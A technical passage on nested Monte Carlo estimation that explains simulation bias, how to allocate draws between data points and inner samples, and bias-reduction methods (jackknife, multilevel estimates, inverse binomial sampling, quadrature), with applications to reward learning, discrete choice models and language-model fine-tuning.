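A nested estimator with $N$ data points and $M$ inner draws for each uses $T = NM$ draws in total. With $T$ fixed, one can either increase $N$ to reduce random error or increase $M$ to estimate each inner average more accurately, which reduces bias. Published theory gives the best balance for estimating an average. Reward learning differs because human answers usually cost far more than random draws and the goal is to fit a parameter.

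### What the convergence theorems assume

Rainforth and colleagues bound the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Their first bound assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope never exceeds some limit $K$. The leading terms are

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{N} + \frac{K^2\sigma_1^2}{M}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the exact values $f(\gamma)$ across data points, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the average variance of a single inner draw. If $f$ is also smooth, with a second derivative that never exceeds $C$, the bound improves to

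$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{N} + \frac{C^2\sigma_1^4}{4M^2}$$

The last term is the square of the second-order bias formula, with the largest possible curvature in place of the actual one.

The two bounds differ because a Lipschitz function can have corners, as in the earlier choice between two equally good roads. In that example, quadrupling the number of simulated futures only halved the bias, so the squared bias shrank in proportion to $1/M$ instead of $1/M^2$.

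The logarithm satisfies neither assumption, since its slope grows without limit near zero. The bounds still apply if every estimated probability stays above some floor, but the constants can be very large. With a floor of 0.01, $K$ is 100 and $C$ is 10,000, so the rates are more useful than the bounds.

### The best split of a fixed number of draws

For a smooth function, write the error as $A/N + B/M^2$ and replace $N$ with $T/M$:

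$$\frac{AM}{T} + \frac{B}{M^2}$$

The slope is zero when $M^3 = 2BT/A$. The best $M$ therefore grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the best $N$ as $T^{2/3}$, so $N$ is proportional to $M^2$ and the error falls as $1/T^{2/3}$. With only the Lipschitz assumption, the same steps give $M^2 = BT/A$, so $N$ is proportional to $M$ and the error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, a million draws should cover 10,000 data points with 100 draws each if the function is smooth, and 1,000 data points with 1,000 draws each if it has corners.

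Some models nest more deeply, as when a poker player simulates an opponent who is simulating her. With $D$ levels of nesting, Rainforth and colleagues show that the error falls at best as $1/T^{2/(D+2)}$ for smooth functions and $1/T^{1/(D+1)}$ for Lipschitz ones. For smooth functions, the number of outer samples should be proportional to the square of the number at each inner level. The table shows how many times more draws a program needs to make its typical error ten times smaller.

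| Levels of nesting | Smooth functions | Lipschitz functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

### Allocation experiments

Rainforth and colleagues tested these rates on the logarithmic example in which a fixed $M$ gave a wrong answer. Over 1,000 runs, the error fell at the predicted rate both when $N$ was proportional to $M$ and when it was proportional to $M^2$.

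They then set $N = T^\alpha$ and looked for the best exponent. Theory gives $\alpha = 2/3$ for very large budgets. The best value was about 0.5 for a budget of a thousand draws, or roughly 32 data points with 32 draws each. It rose to about 0.6 for ten million draws, or roughly 16,000 data points with 630 draws each. At that larger budget, an exponent of 2/3 would have meant about 46,000 data points with 215 draws each.

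The constants $A$ and $B$ account for this gap. In this example, the exact logarithms vary little between data points, with a variance of 0.014, while the relative variance of an inner draw averages 0.89. This makes the best $M$ about $3.0\,T^{1/3}$, which corresponds to exponents of 0.51 and 0.60 at the two budgets. The factor of 3 stays the same as $T$ grows, but it affects the exponent less. Rough estimates of the two variances are therefore a better guide for choosing $M$ than the exponent alone.

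The best split also depends on the problem. For a model with two levels of nesting and a million draws, Rainforth and colleagues searched automatically for the best split, then repeated the search after making the outermost variable ten times smaller.

| Split | Outer samples | Middle samples | Innermost samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for very large budgets, ignoring constants | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
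| Best for the original model | 1,500 | 10 | 64 |
| Best with a smaller outer variable | 190 | 47 | 111 |

With less variation between outer samples, the program needed fewer of them and could spend more draws on the inner averages.

### When the outer samples are human choices

Reward learning calculates a parameter from nested averages, and this calculation can magnify their errors. Kouye and Mazo (2024), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, study a similar case, the share of a simulator's variation that is due to one input. This share is a ratio of nested estimates, and its mean squared error can be infinite if the denominator can come close to zero. The shift formula divides by the information, so it carries a similar risk.

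Kouye and Mazo give the limit of their estimate when $M$ is fixed and $N$ grows. If the simulator's random noise has four times the variance of the effects under study, the estimate approaches half the true share with four runs per setting and 90% of it with 36.

Lee's 1995 result on simulated likelihood applies directly to fitted parameters. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* explains that the estimate converges to the truth as long as $M$ grows without limit, however slowly. The usual confidence intervals require $M$ to grow faster than $\sqrt{N}$, the stricter condition given earlier. Under that condition, the simulated estimate is as precise in large samples as one based on exact probabilities.

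The split that minimizes squared error does not meet the stricter condition, because making $N$ proportional to $M^2$ makes $M$ grow only as $\sqrt{N}$. For a smooth function, the squared bias at this split is half the variance, so the bias is 0.71 standard errors and a 95% interval contains the true value only 89% of the time. A researcher who needs reliable intervals should use more inner draws than this split provides.

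### A working rule

Let the bias in a fitted parameter be $b/M$ and its standard error $s/\sqrt{N}$. To keep the bias below a fraction $\rho$ of the standard error, a program needs

$$M \ge \frac{b}{\rho s}\sqrt{N}$$

This makes $M$ a constant times the square root of $N$, the number of human choices. In the ten-behaviour example, $b$ is 3.9 and $s$ is 2.0. Keeping the bias below a quarter of the standard error then takes $7.8\sqrt{N}$ draws.

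| Bias in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval | Draws for 1,000 demonstrations | Draws for 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 61 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 123 | 388 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 245 | 776 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 613 | 1,940 |

If each demonstration has its own batch of draws, the total number of draws grows as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. Keeping the bias to a quarter of a standard error takes 245,000 draws for 1,000 demonstrations and 7.8 million for 10,000.

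The constant depends on the problem. For the delivery robot, whose noise grows with the reward, suppose a single simulated trip measures the time saved with a variance of 4. The rule then gives about $5.5\sqrt{N}$ simulated trips per comparison, and twice as many if the variance is 8. The rule holds the bias at a fixed fraction of the standard error, so it does not strictly meet Lee's condition, but 94% coverage is usually close enough for a real dataset.

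Lee's condition describes only how $M$ should grow, so it does not give the constant. Schrey, Schäffer and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Simulated Likelihood*, looked at how health economists choose $M$. Of nine studies, three did not report the number of draws. Of the rest, the smallest study had 2,467 observations and used 1,600 draws, while the largest had 109,349 observations and used 200. By the square-root rule, the largest study would have needed about 10,700 draws to match the smallest, if both had the same constant. Both studies used evenly spaced Halton draws, which usually reduce the bias. Computing time is a likely reason for the largest study's low number of draws, since one of its models had not converged after four days.

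*Interdependent Hitting Times* (2026) fits a model of interacting players by simulated likelihood and applies the square-root condition to its own simulations. It concludes that the number of draws should at least double, which would more than double the current 25-hour computation time.

### Separate prices for labels and draws

Now suppose that a human label costs $c_L$ and an inner draw costs $c_D$. With $M$ draws for each label, the total budget is $C = N(c_L + c_D M)$. The mean squared error of the fitted parameter is approximately $s^2/N + b^2/M^2$. Substituting for $N$ and setting the slope to zero gives

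$$M^3 = \frac{2b^2 C}{s^2 c_D}, \qquad N = \frac{C}{c_L + c_D M}$$

The formula for $M$ does not include the price of a label, so under a fixed budget, more expensive labels reduce the number of labels but leave the number of draws per label unchanged.

The table applies this to the ten-behaviour example, with a budget of 1,000 dollars and demonstrations at one dollar each.

| Price per draw | Draws per demonstration | Demonstrations | Budget spent on draws | Bias in standard errors |
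|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 cents | 422 | 960 | 4% | 0.14 |
| 1 cent | 91 | 524 | 48% | 0.49 |
| 10 cents | 42 | 192 | 81% | 0.64 |

At the split with the lowest error, the squared bias divided by the variance is half the share of the budget spent on draws. When draws are cheap, spending a few percent of the budget on them is therefore enough to make the bias almost harmless. When draws are expensive, as with long robot simulations or answers from a large language model, the best split leaves a substantial bias. The cost $c_D$ should include repeated draws over the whole fit. If training goes through the data 20 times and makes new draws each time, $c_D$ is 20 times the cost of one draw.

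Often the human data already exist and only computation is limited. Suppose there are 10,000 demonstrations and enough computation for 100,000 draws. With ten draws per demonstration, the fitted reward is 2.67 instead of 2, an error of 0.67. With only 1,100 demonstrations and 91 draws for each, the typical error is 0.07. Discarding 89% of the demonstrations therefore makes the fit much more accurate, although sharing draws between demonstrations works even better.

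### Checking by doubling the draws

In practice, $b$ is unknown, but fitting the same human data with $M$ draws and again with $2M$ gives an estimate of it. If the bias is $b/M$ in the first fit, it is $b/(2M)$ in the second. The two fits therefore differ by $b/(2M)$, the same amount as the bias remaining in the second.

In the ten-behaviour example, going from 100 to 200 draws lowers the fitted reward by about 0.02. The bias remaining at 200 draws is also about 0.02, which is about one standard error with 10,000 demonstrations. Reducing the bias to a quarter of a standard error takes four times as many draws, or about 800, close to the 776 in the table.

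A second doubling shows whether the $1/M$ formula applies. If it does, each change should be about half the one before. With 10, 20 and 40 draws, the fitted reward is 2.67, 2.24 and 2.11, so the changes are 0.43 and 0.13. The second is less than a third of the first, so ten draws were too few for the formula to apply. The last change suggests a remaining bias of 0.13 at 40 draws, and the actual bias is 0.11.

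Chance differences between sets of random numbers can hide the pattern. Repeating each fit with several sets and comparing the averages reduces this problem, and the scatter between repeats shows the size of the chance error. The standard errors should also be stable, as Chiou and Walker recommend.

A shortage of draws can show up in the log-likelihood but not in the parameters. In artificial data from *Designed Quadrature to Approximate Integrals in Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation* (2020), going from 100 to 1,000 Halton draws reduced the average parameter error only from 5.4% to 5.2%, but raised the log-likelihood by 8.2 points, enough to change which of two models looks better. Estimation time rose in proportion to the number of draws, from 7.3 to 73.3 seconds.

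An estimate can stay the same when draws are added and still be wrong. In the two-choice example, the fitted taste spread is 0 with one draw and still 0 with two, although the true spread is 2. Another useful test is to generate artificial choices from a known reward, with about as much data as in the real study, and see whether the fit recovers that reward. Schrey and colleagues also describe a formal test for simulation bias that Vassilis Hajivassiliou published in 2000, but none of the studies in their table used it.

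### Fixed, shared and fresh draws

Economists usually keep one set of random numbers for the whole fit, because new draws at every step make the objective jump around and a standard optimizer may never converge. Schrey and colleagues call this problem "chatter".

Operations researchers study the same nested objectives under the name conditional stochastic optimization. In *Sample Complexity of Sample Average Approximation for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, Hu, Chen and He (2019) analyse how much worse parameters fitted with fixed draws are than the best parameters under the exact objective. For a smooth $f$ and an objective that rises at least quadratically away from its minimum, this loss is at most of order $1/N + 1/M$. The bound suggests increasing $N$ and $M$ at the same rate, with $N$ proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Their simulations of logistic regression with noisy features, the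 same kind of problem as the delivery robot's, agreed with this scaling when the noise was large.

The shift formula gives a more favourable rate than the bound. It makes the parameter error proportional to $1/M$, so the loss from bias falls as $1/M^2$ and $N$ should grow as $M^2$. The bound is weaker because it allows for the whole error in the objective, whereas only the slope of that error moves the optimum. The simulations do not show which rate holds for very large budgets, since the example with known constants also favoured $\sqrt{T}$ at a thousand draws.

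Hu, Chen and He also consider sharing one set of draws among all data points, which is possible when the inner distribution is the same for each. With 1,000 data points and 1,000 draws, sharing reduces the total number of samples from 1,001,000 to 2,000. Sharing also gave better results in their simulations.

All demonstrations in the ten-behaviour example have the same normalizer, so the program can pool its 100,000 draws into one estimate. The draws then add a chance error of about 0.01 to the fitted reward, and the 10,000 demonstrations contribute a standard error of 0.02. The typical total error is 0.023, about a third of the error from discarding data. The pooled set must be large because its chance error falls only as $1/\sqrt{M}$. Sharing draws saves less work in mixed logit, where the program must still calculate the probability of each person's choices under each shared taste draw.

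Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each based on a few data points. In *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study a version in which each step picks a data point, averages $m$ fresh inner draws for it, and follows the gradient of $f$ at that average. If $m$ stays fixed, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the expected $m$-draw objective. Fresh draws prevent the fit from adapting to one set of random numbers, but they do not remove nested bias, so longer training brings the parameters closer to the biased optimum.

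Training reaches the true optimum only if $m$ grows over time. If $f$ is smooth and the objective is convex, about $\sqrt{t}$ draws at step $t$ are enough. A run of 10,000 steps then ends with 100 draws per step and uses about 667,000 draws in total. The table shows how much the total number of samples must increase to halve the target error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Objective to minimize | No inner average | Smooth $f$ | Lipschitz $f$ |
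|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (a single, clearly curved valley) | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Convex (may be flat at the bottom) | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| Weakly convex (may have several valleys) | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |

The last row covers some neural-network objectives. Its target is weaker because the theory guarantees only a point where the objective is nearly flat, which may not be the best point. These figures come from worst-case bounds, so a particular problem may need fewer samples.

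Fresh draws are more useful when the gradient is unbiased. Lee and colleagues construct such a gradient for multinomial probit, a choice model with normally distributed noise. The number of draws can then stay fixed as the dataset grows, because extra draws reduce only the random error. Their confidence intervals include this error, which matters when there are about as many training steps as observations.

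When no unbiased gradient is available, a partial correction still reduces the number of draws needed. *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2023) proves that a corrected method needs an inner batch of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to reach a gradient of size $\varepsilon$. Without the correction, the bias from $m$ inner draws shrinks only as $1/m$, so the batch must be of order $1/\varepsilon$. For a target of 0.01, ignoring constants, the correction reduces the batch from 100 draws per step to 10.

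## Ways to remove or reduce the bias

The simplest remedy for nested bias is to draw more inner samples, but halving the bias takes twice the computation. Other methods reduce it faster, and a few remove it with one or two draws per data point. These alternatives usually make the fit noisier or work only for certain kinds of model.

### Using the sampled quantity linearly

*A Method of Simulated Moments for Estimation of Discrete Response Models* (McFadden, 1987) showed how to fit a choice model without taking the logarithm of a simulated probability. The method was mainly for multinomial probit, where direct numerical integration was practical for at most four options.

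It starts from a property of exact maximum likelihood. At the best-fitting parameters, a weighted sum of prediction errors is zero:

$$\sum_n \sum_j W_{nj}\,\big(d_{nj} - P_{nj}(\theta)\big) = 0$$

Here $d_{nj}$ is 1 if person $n$ chose option $j$ and 0 otherwise, $P_{nj}$ is the predicted probability of that choice, and $W_{nj}$ is a weight. Maximum likelihood uses the slope of $\log P_{nj}$ as the weight. McFadden replaces $P_{nj}$ with a simulated probability and finds the parameters that bring the sum closest to zero. The simulated probability enters linearly, so its errors cancel across people and the fit converges to the true parameters even with one draw per person.

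This requires separate draws for each person and weights that do not depend on those draws. If a program computes the weights and the probabilities from the same draws, their errors are correlated and the method turns back into simulated likelihood. The weights can be rough approximations, because imprecise weights make the estimates less precise but do not bias them.

When the program simulates $M$ whole choices per person and counts them, the variance of the estimates is $1 + 1/M$ times what exact probabilities would give. One simulated choice per person therefore gives 50% of the efficiency of exact probabilities, and nine give 90%.

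In the earlier example where everyone chooses twice, the true taste spread is 2, but simulated likelihood with one draw per person estimates it as 0. The method of simulated moments could instead estimate the spread by matching the share of people who choose the same option twice. For each person, the program draws a taste, simulates two choices and checks whether they agree. With many people, the simulated share equals the observed 79% when the spread is 2. With 1,000 people, the standard error of the estimated spread is 0.11 with one simulated pair of choices per person and 0.085 with nine, compared with 0.08 for exact probabilities.

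Simulated choices flip suddenly as the parameters change, so the objective has jumps that standard optimizers cannot handle. Bastin and Cirillo give this as a reason simulated likelihood remains more popular. McFadden also describes smooth simulators, and in mixed logit the average of the Boltzmann probabilities is already smooth.

### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

The second-order formula says that the logarithm of an inner average is too low by about $\sigma^2/(2M\gamma^2)$. Bastin and Cirillo estimate this quantity from the same draws and add it back. If $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the draws, the corrected logarithm is

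$$\log \hat\gamma_M + \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{2M\hat\gamma_M^2}$$

The jackknife achieves much the same without a formula for the bias. It recomputes the logarithm $M$ times, leaving out a different draw each time. If $\hat\gamma_{-i}$ is the average without draw $i$, the estimate is

$$M \log \hat\gamma_M - \frac{M-1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \hat\gamma_{-i}$$

The part of the bias proportional to $1/M$ cancels, because $M \cdot \frac{1}{M} = (M-1) \cdot \frac{1}{M-1}$. According to *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018), this reduces bias but increases variance, and the result is no longer a lower bound on the exact logarithm.

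Richardson extrapolation uses the same two results as the doubling check. If twice as many draws halve the bias, then subtracting the result with fewer draws from twice the result with more draws removes the bias. The table shows all three methods on the running example, in which each draw is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance and the correct logarithm is −0.6931.

| Estimate from ten draws | Expected value | Remaining bias |
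|---|---|---|
| Plain logarithm | −0.7122 | −0.0190 |
| Second-order correction | −0.6924 | +0.0008 |
| Jackknife | −0.6920 | +0.0012 |
| Extrapolation from 5 and 10 draws | −0.6910 | +0.0021 |

Extrapolation also works on fitted parameters. In the example with ten behaviours and a true reward of 2, the fitted reward is 2.24 with 20 draws and 2.11 with 40. Extrapolating gives $2 \times 2.11 - 2.24 = 1.98$. Using fits with 10 and 20 draws gives 1.81, which is too low because the bias does not yet follow the $1/M$ pattern. If the two fits use separate random numbers, the extrapolated value has six times the simulation variance of the larger fit. Splitting one set of draws into halves for the smaller fits avoids most of this increase.

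In Bastin and Cirillo's artificial data, the second-order correction reduced the error in the parameters by 50% to about 90% when each person made one choice, and mostly by 15% to 60% when each made ten. In one case, with 500 draws and 1,000 people making ten choices each, it increased the error by about 10%. They attribute the increase to the optimisation bias described earlier, which the correction does not address.

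On the German travel diary, the correction reduced the parameter error by 20% to 62% in the three cases where it helped significantly. With 2,000 tours and 2,000 draws, it raised the interquartile range of the value of time from 13.4 to 17.6 marks, about halfway to the 22.1 marks found with 10,000 draws. The correction takes almost no computation and barely changed the variance of the log-likelihood.

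These methods fail when the draws miss important cases. In the earlier example, one person in a hundred is certain to make the recorded choice and the others almost never make it, so ten draws miss the rare people 90% of the time. When that happens, all the draws are equal and none of the three methods changes the estimate. On average, the second-order correction adds only 0.05 to an estimate whose bias is −1.95.

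*U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) applies the jackknife to subsets of a larger pool of draws. The program averages the logarithm over subsets of $m$ draws and over subsets of $m-1$, then combines the two averages as above. The bias depends only on $m$, so enlarging the pool reduces the variance without changing the bias. One experiment used a pool of 24 draws with $m = 8$.

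### Simulating until a match

Kolmogorov's result rules out an unbiased estimate of $\log p$ from a fixed number of match-or-miss draws, but the number of draws can be random. Van Opheusden and colleagues use this in inverse binomial sampling, which suits models that can only simulate responses. The program simulates responses until one matches the real response. If the match comes on attempt $K$, the estimate is

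$$-\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

or 0 if the first attempt matches. The term $1/k$ appears only if the first $k$ attempts all miss, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected estimate is therefore the infinite series for $\log p$ given earlier. With $p = 0.5$, the estimate is 0 half the time, −1 a quarter of the time and −1.5 an eighth of the time, and the average over all cases is −0.693.

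The method needs $1/p$ simulations on average for a response with probability $p$. A response with probability 0.5 takes about two, and a glaring mistake with probability 0.005 takes about 200, so the method runs the most simulations where a fixed number would do the most harm. The variance of each estimate never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

In one test, a simulated participant judged 600 times whether a pattern was tilted left or right. With a fixed number of simulations per judgement, the estimate of the participant's perceptual noise was strongly biased below 20 simulations, and the estimated rate of random guessing was still inaccurate at 100. Inverse binomial sampling estimated both reasonably well with an average of about two simulations per judgement.

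The total can still be noisy. For 600 responses with probability 0.5, the log-likelihood estimate from one pass has a standard deviation of about 19 points, so the program has to average several passes or use an optimizer that tolerates noise. The method is impractical for long text because an exact match almost never occurs.

### Multilevel estimates

Multilevel Monte Carlo starts with a cheap, biased estimate and adds corrections. Let $g_\ell$ be the result of applying $f$ to an average of $2^\ell$ inner draws. The expected value at the highest level, $L$, is

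$$\mathbb{E}[g_L] = \mathbb{E}[g_0] + \mathbb{E}[g_1 - g_0] + \mathbb{E}[g_2 - g_1] + \cdots + \mathbb{E}[g_L - g_{L-1}]$$

This sum telescopes because each $g_\ell$ except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the running example, the single-draw logarithm averages −0.916. Increasing the number of draws to two, four and then eight adds 0.112, 0.060 and 0.027, which brings the average to −0.717. Writing the estimate as a sum lets the program estimate each correction from a different number of data points. With a fixed set of human choices, it can estimate the corrections that need the most computation from a small random subset.

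This works only if the corrections vary little. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel Nested Simulation for Efficient Risk Estimation*, describe an antithetic version that uses the same inner draws on both sides of each difference. It splits the draws into two halves with averages $\hat\gamma_a$ and $\hat\gamma_b$, and computes

$$f\!\left(\frac{\hat\gamma_a + \hat\gamma_b}{2}\right) - \frac{f(\hat\gamma_a) + f(\hat\gamma_b)}{2}$$

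If $f$ were a straight line, this difference would always be zero. For a smooth curve, only a small term proportional to $(\hat\gamma_a - \hat\gamma_b)^2$ remains. With two draws in the running example, the correction is 0 if they are equal and 0.223 if they differ. Its variance is 0.012, compared with 0.48 for the single-draw logarithm.

Each doubling of the draws doubles the computation needed for the correction but divides the correction's variance by about four. As a result, making the typical error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many draws, the same as for an ordinary average, whereas plain nesting needs 1,000 times as many. For a function with a jump, such as the clinic's treatment threshold, the factor is about 316, and the antithetic split does not reduce it. Giles and Haji-Ali bring it back close to 100 by using more inner draws when the estimate is near the threshold.

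The method also suits cases where a person chooses between a known payoff and one that the program must estimate, as in the earlier road junction example. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Biased and Antithetic Sampling* (Haji-Ali and Spence, 2023) studies the maximum of these two payoffs when the program can only approximate individual payoffs. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the computation required then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ under strict conditions and as $|\log \varepsilon|^3/\varepsilon^2$ under looser ones.

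### Random truncation and infinite variance

Stopping at level $L$ leaves the same bias as an estimate that uses $2^L$ inner draws. A program can remove this bias by picking a level at random, computing only that level's correction, and dividing it by the probability of picking that level. The expected value of the result equals the infinite sum.

The probabilities have to keep both the expected number of draws and the variance finite. If they fall by a factor of less than two per level, the expected number of draws is infinite. For a smooth function with antithetic halves, the variance is infinite if the factor is more than four, because the program divides rare corrections by probabilities that shrink faster than the corrections' variance. A factor of about 2.8 keeps both finite. If the function has a jump, the variance of the corrections falls too slowly for any factor to keep both finite.

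*SUMO* (Luo, Beatson and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that adds one draw at a time. The program picks a random stopping point $K$, computes the logarithm of the running average after each draw, and divides the $k$th change by the probability of getting that far. The resulting estimate of $\log p$ is unbiased, but the changes lack the cancellation between halves. Luo and colleagues show that the mean squared change falls as $1/k^2$. At this rate, any stopping rule that guarantees finite variance requires an infinite expected number of draws.

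They settle for a rule that reaches step $k$ with probability $1/k$ up to step 80 and is much less likely to continue after that. The resulting estimate uses about five terms on average and is not guaranteed to have finite variance. In their experiments, the squared changes fell faster than $1/k^2$, and models trained with this estimate fitted test data better than models trained on the biased estimate with the same average amount of computation.

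### Placing the draws better

Evenly spread draws, such as the Halton sequences described earlier, usually reduce the bias. *Quasi-random simulation of discrete choice models* (Sándor and Train, 2004) compared independent draws with two kinds of Halton sequence and four nets, which are also evenly spread, in a mixed logit model. All six did far better than independent draws. Two of the nets beat the Halton sequences and two did worse.

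Quadrature goes further by choosing both the points and their weights. In one dimension, a rule with $n$ points can exactly average any polynomial of degree up to $2n-1$. Three points are enough for degree 5, but combining such rules across 20 dimensions would take $3^{20}$ points, or about 3.5 billion. Sparse grids reduce this to 841 points, but some of their weights are negative, so an estimated probability can be negative, in which case it has no real logarithm.

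*Designed Quadrature to Approximate Integrals in Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation* tests quadrature rules whose weights are always positive. An optimizer finds the points and weights in advance, and researchers can reuse them in any model with the same number of varying tastes. The artificial data had 1,000 people making five choices each. The table compares the average percentage error in the parameters.

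| Varying tastes | Halton draws | Error | Quadrature points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, uncorrelated | 1,000 | 5.2% | 50 | 5.2% |
| 3, correlated | 1,000 | 8.7% | 100 | 9.3% |
| 5, uncorrelated | 1,000 | 5.2% | 200 | 5.3% |
| 5, correlated | 1,000 | 12.5% | 300 | 12.9% |
| 10, uncorrelated | 300 | 15.8% | 100 | 14.4% |
| 10, correlated | 300 | 66.7% | 300 | 54.6% |

In the first row, quadrature took 3.4 seconds instead of 73.3. The savings shrink when tastes are correlated, and with ten correlated tastes neither method gives usable estimates at these sizes.

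The paper also fitted a model of travel choices to a survey of 1,000 New Yorkers. A rule with 200 points gave a higher log-likelihood than 1,000 Halton draws (−5445.2 against −5453.0) in about a fifth of the time. But another 200-point rule, exact for polynomials only up to degree 5 rather than 6, gave −5491.5, which was worse than 200 Halton draws. The better rule gave −5437.2 with 300 points, so its result was still changing as points were added. Quadrature error is not random and can have either sign, so a higher log-likelihood does not prove greater accuracy. Refitting with more points or a higher degree is still necessary.

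### Replacing the logarithm

Maximum likelihood is one of many scoring rules that reward accurate predictions, and some of the others work with few draws. *Simulated MLE for Discrete Choices using Transformed Simulated Frequencies* (Lee and Song, 2012) simulates each person's choice several times and replaces the logarithm with a function of the counts. With two options and two simulations, the score is −1 if neither simulated choice matches the real one and 0 otherwise.

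If the model predicts A with probability $p$ and people choose A 70% of the time, the expected score is

$$-0.7\,(1-p)^2 - 0.3\,p^2$$

The objective is highest at $p = 0.7$, the correct answer. With any fixed number of simulations from two upwards, the method converges to the true parameters, and a count of zero causes no problems. However, convergence is slow because the objective has jumps. Making the error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many people, rather than 100 times as many, unless the number of simulations grows faster than $\sqrt{N}$.

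A program that can compute each imagined person's choice probability can use a similar quadratic score without the jumps. The score contains the square of the average probability, and multiplying the probabilities from two independent draws gives an unbiased estimate of that square. With two draws per person in the two-choice example, this score gives the correct taste spread of 2, whereas the log-likelihood gives 0.

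The same idea appears in answer-level fine-tuning, which trains a language model according to the distribution of its final answers, whatever reasoning led to them. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study rewards of the form $\beta \log q$, where $q$ is the probability of an answer and $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. The program estimates $q$ from $K$ attempts at a problem, typically about 16, as the share $X/K$ that gave the answer. By the second-order formula, the bias in the reward is

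$$-\beta\,\frac{1-q}{2Kq}$$

With 16 attempts and $\beta = 1$, the bias is about −0.03 for an answer with probability 0.5 and about −0.59 for one with probability 0.05. Mohri and colleagues conclude that the bias penalizes rare answers and discourages exploration.

However, the derivation treats the count as independent of the attempt that receives the reward, while the paper's algorithm includes that attempt in the count. An answer that receives a reward therefore has a count of at least 1, which makes its estimated probability too high on average. For an answer with probability 0.05, the estimated log probability is 0.68 too high on average, so the algorithm would favour rare answers. Counting only the other attempts would make the derivation apply, and the remedies below need the same change.

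If the reward is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $K$, it has an unbiased estimate. For example, with $X$ matches in $K$ attempts, $X(X-1)/(K(K-1))$ is an unbiased estimate of $q^2$. For 4 matches in 16 attempts, it gives 0.05, while squaring the observed share gives 0.0625. Using such a reward means replacing the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty with another measure of distance, such as squared differences between probabilities.

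Kolmogorov's result rules out an unbiased estimate of the logarithm, so the bias can only be reduced. Mohri and colleagues weight the bias by $q$, because rare answers seldom affect training, and prove that the largest weighted bias cannot shrink faster than $1/K^2$.

A table of $K+1$ rewards, one for each possible count, reduces the bias to order $1/K^2$. A standard optimizer computes the table once in less than a second, and training looks up the reward instead of taking a logarithm. The second-order correction also achieves $1/K^2$ for any fixed $q$, but only $1/K$ when $q$ is itself close to $1/K$. Adding a small constant to every count, a common way to avoid the logarithm of zero, brings back a bias of order $1/K$. A variant of the table has less variance but more bias. The paper contains no training experiments, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

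### Choosing a remedy

The table matches these methods, and some from earlier sections, to the places where nesting occurs.

| Where nesting occurs | Suitable remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Differing tastes, few dimensions | Quadrature or quasi-random draws | Needs checks with more points |
| Differing tastes, many dimensions | Simulated moments, or independent draws with a second-order correction | Less precise estimates, or some remaining bias |
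| Differing tastes, full posterior needed | Pseudo-marginal sampling | Total draws grow with the square of the data |
| Responses that a model can only simulate | Inverse binomial sampling | Rare responses take many simulations |
| Normalizer over behaviours | Picking the demonstration out of a set of baseline samples | Noisy if the baseline rarely resembles the demonstrations |
| Simulated futures | Multilevel estimates with antithetic halves | Smaller gains for functions with jumps |
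| Response likelihoods in diffusion models | Shared draws, as in LLaDA 1.5, with a jackknife | Leaves the gap between the bound and the true likelihood |
| Information gain, yes-or-no answers | Listing the answers | Slightly too low with small ensembles |
| Information gain, free-form answers | Multilevel estimates | High variance when few rewards predict the answer |
| Frequencies of final answers | Polynomial reward or lookup table | Different penalty, or a remaining bias of order $1/K^2$ |
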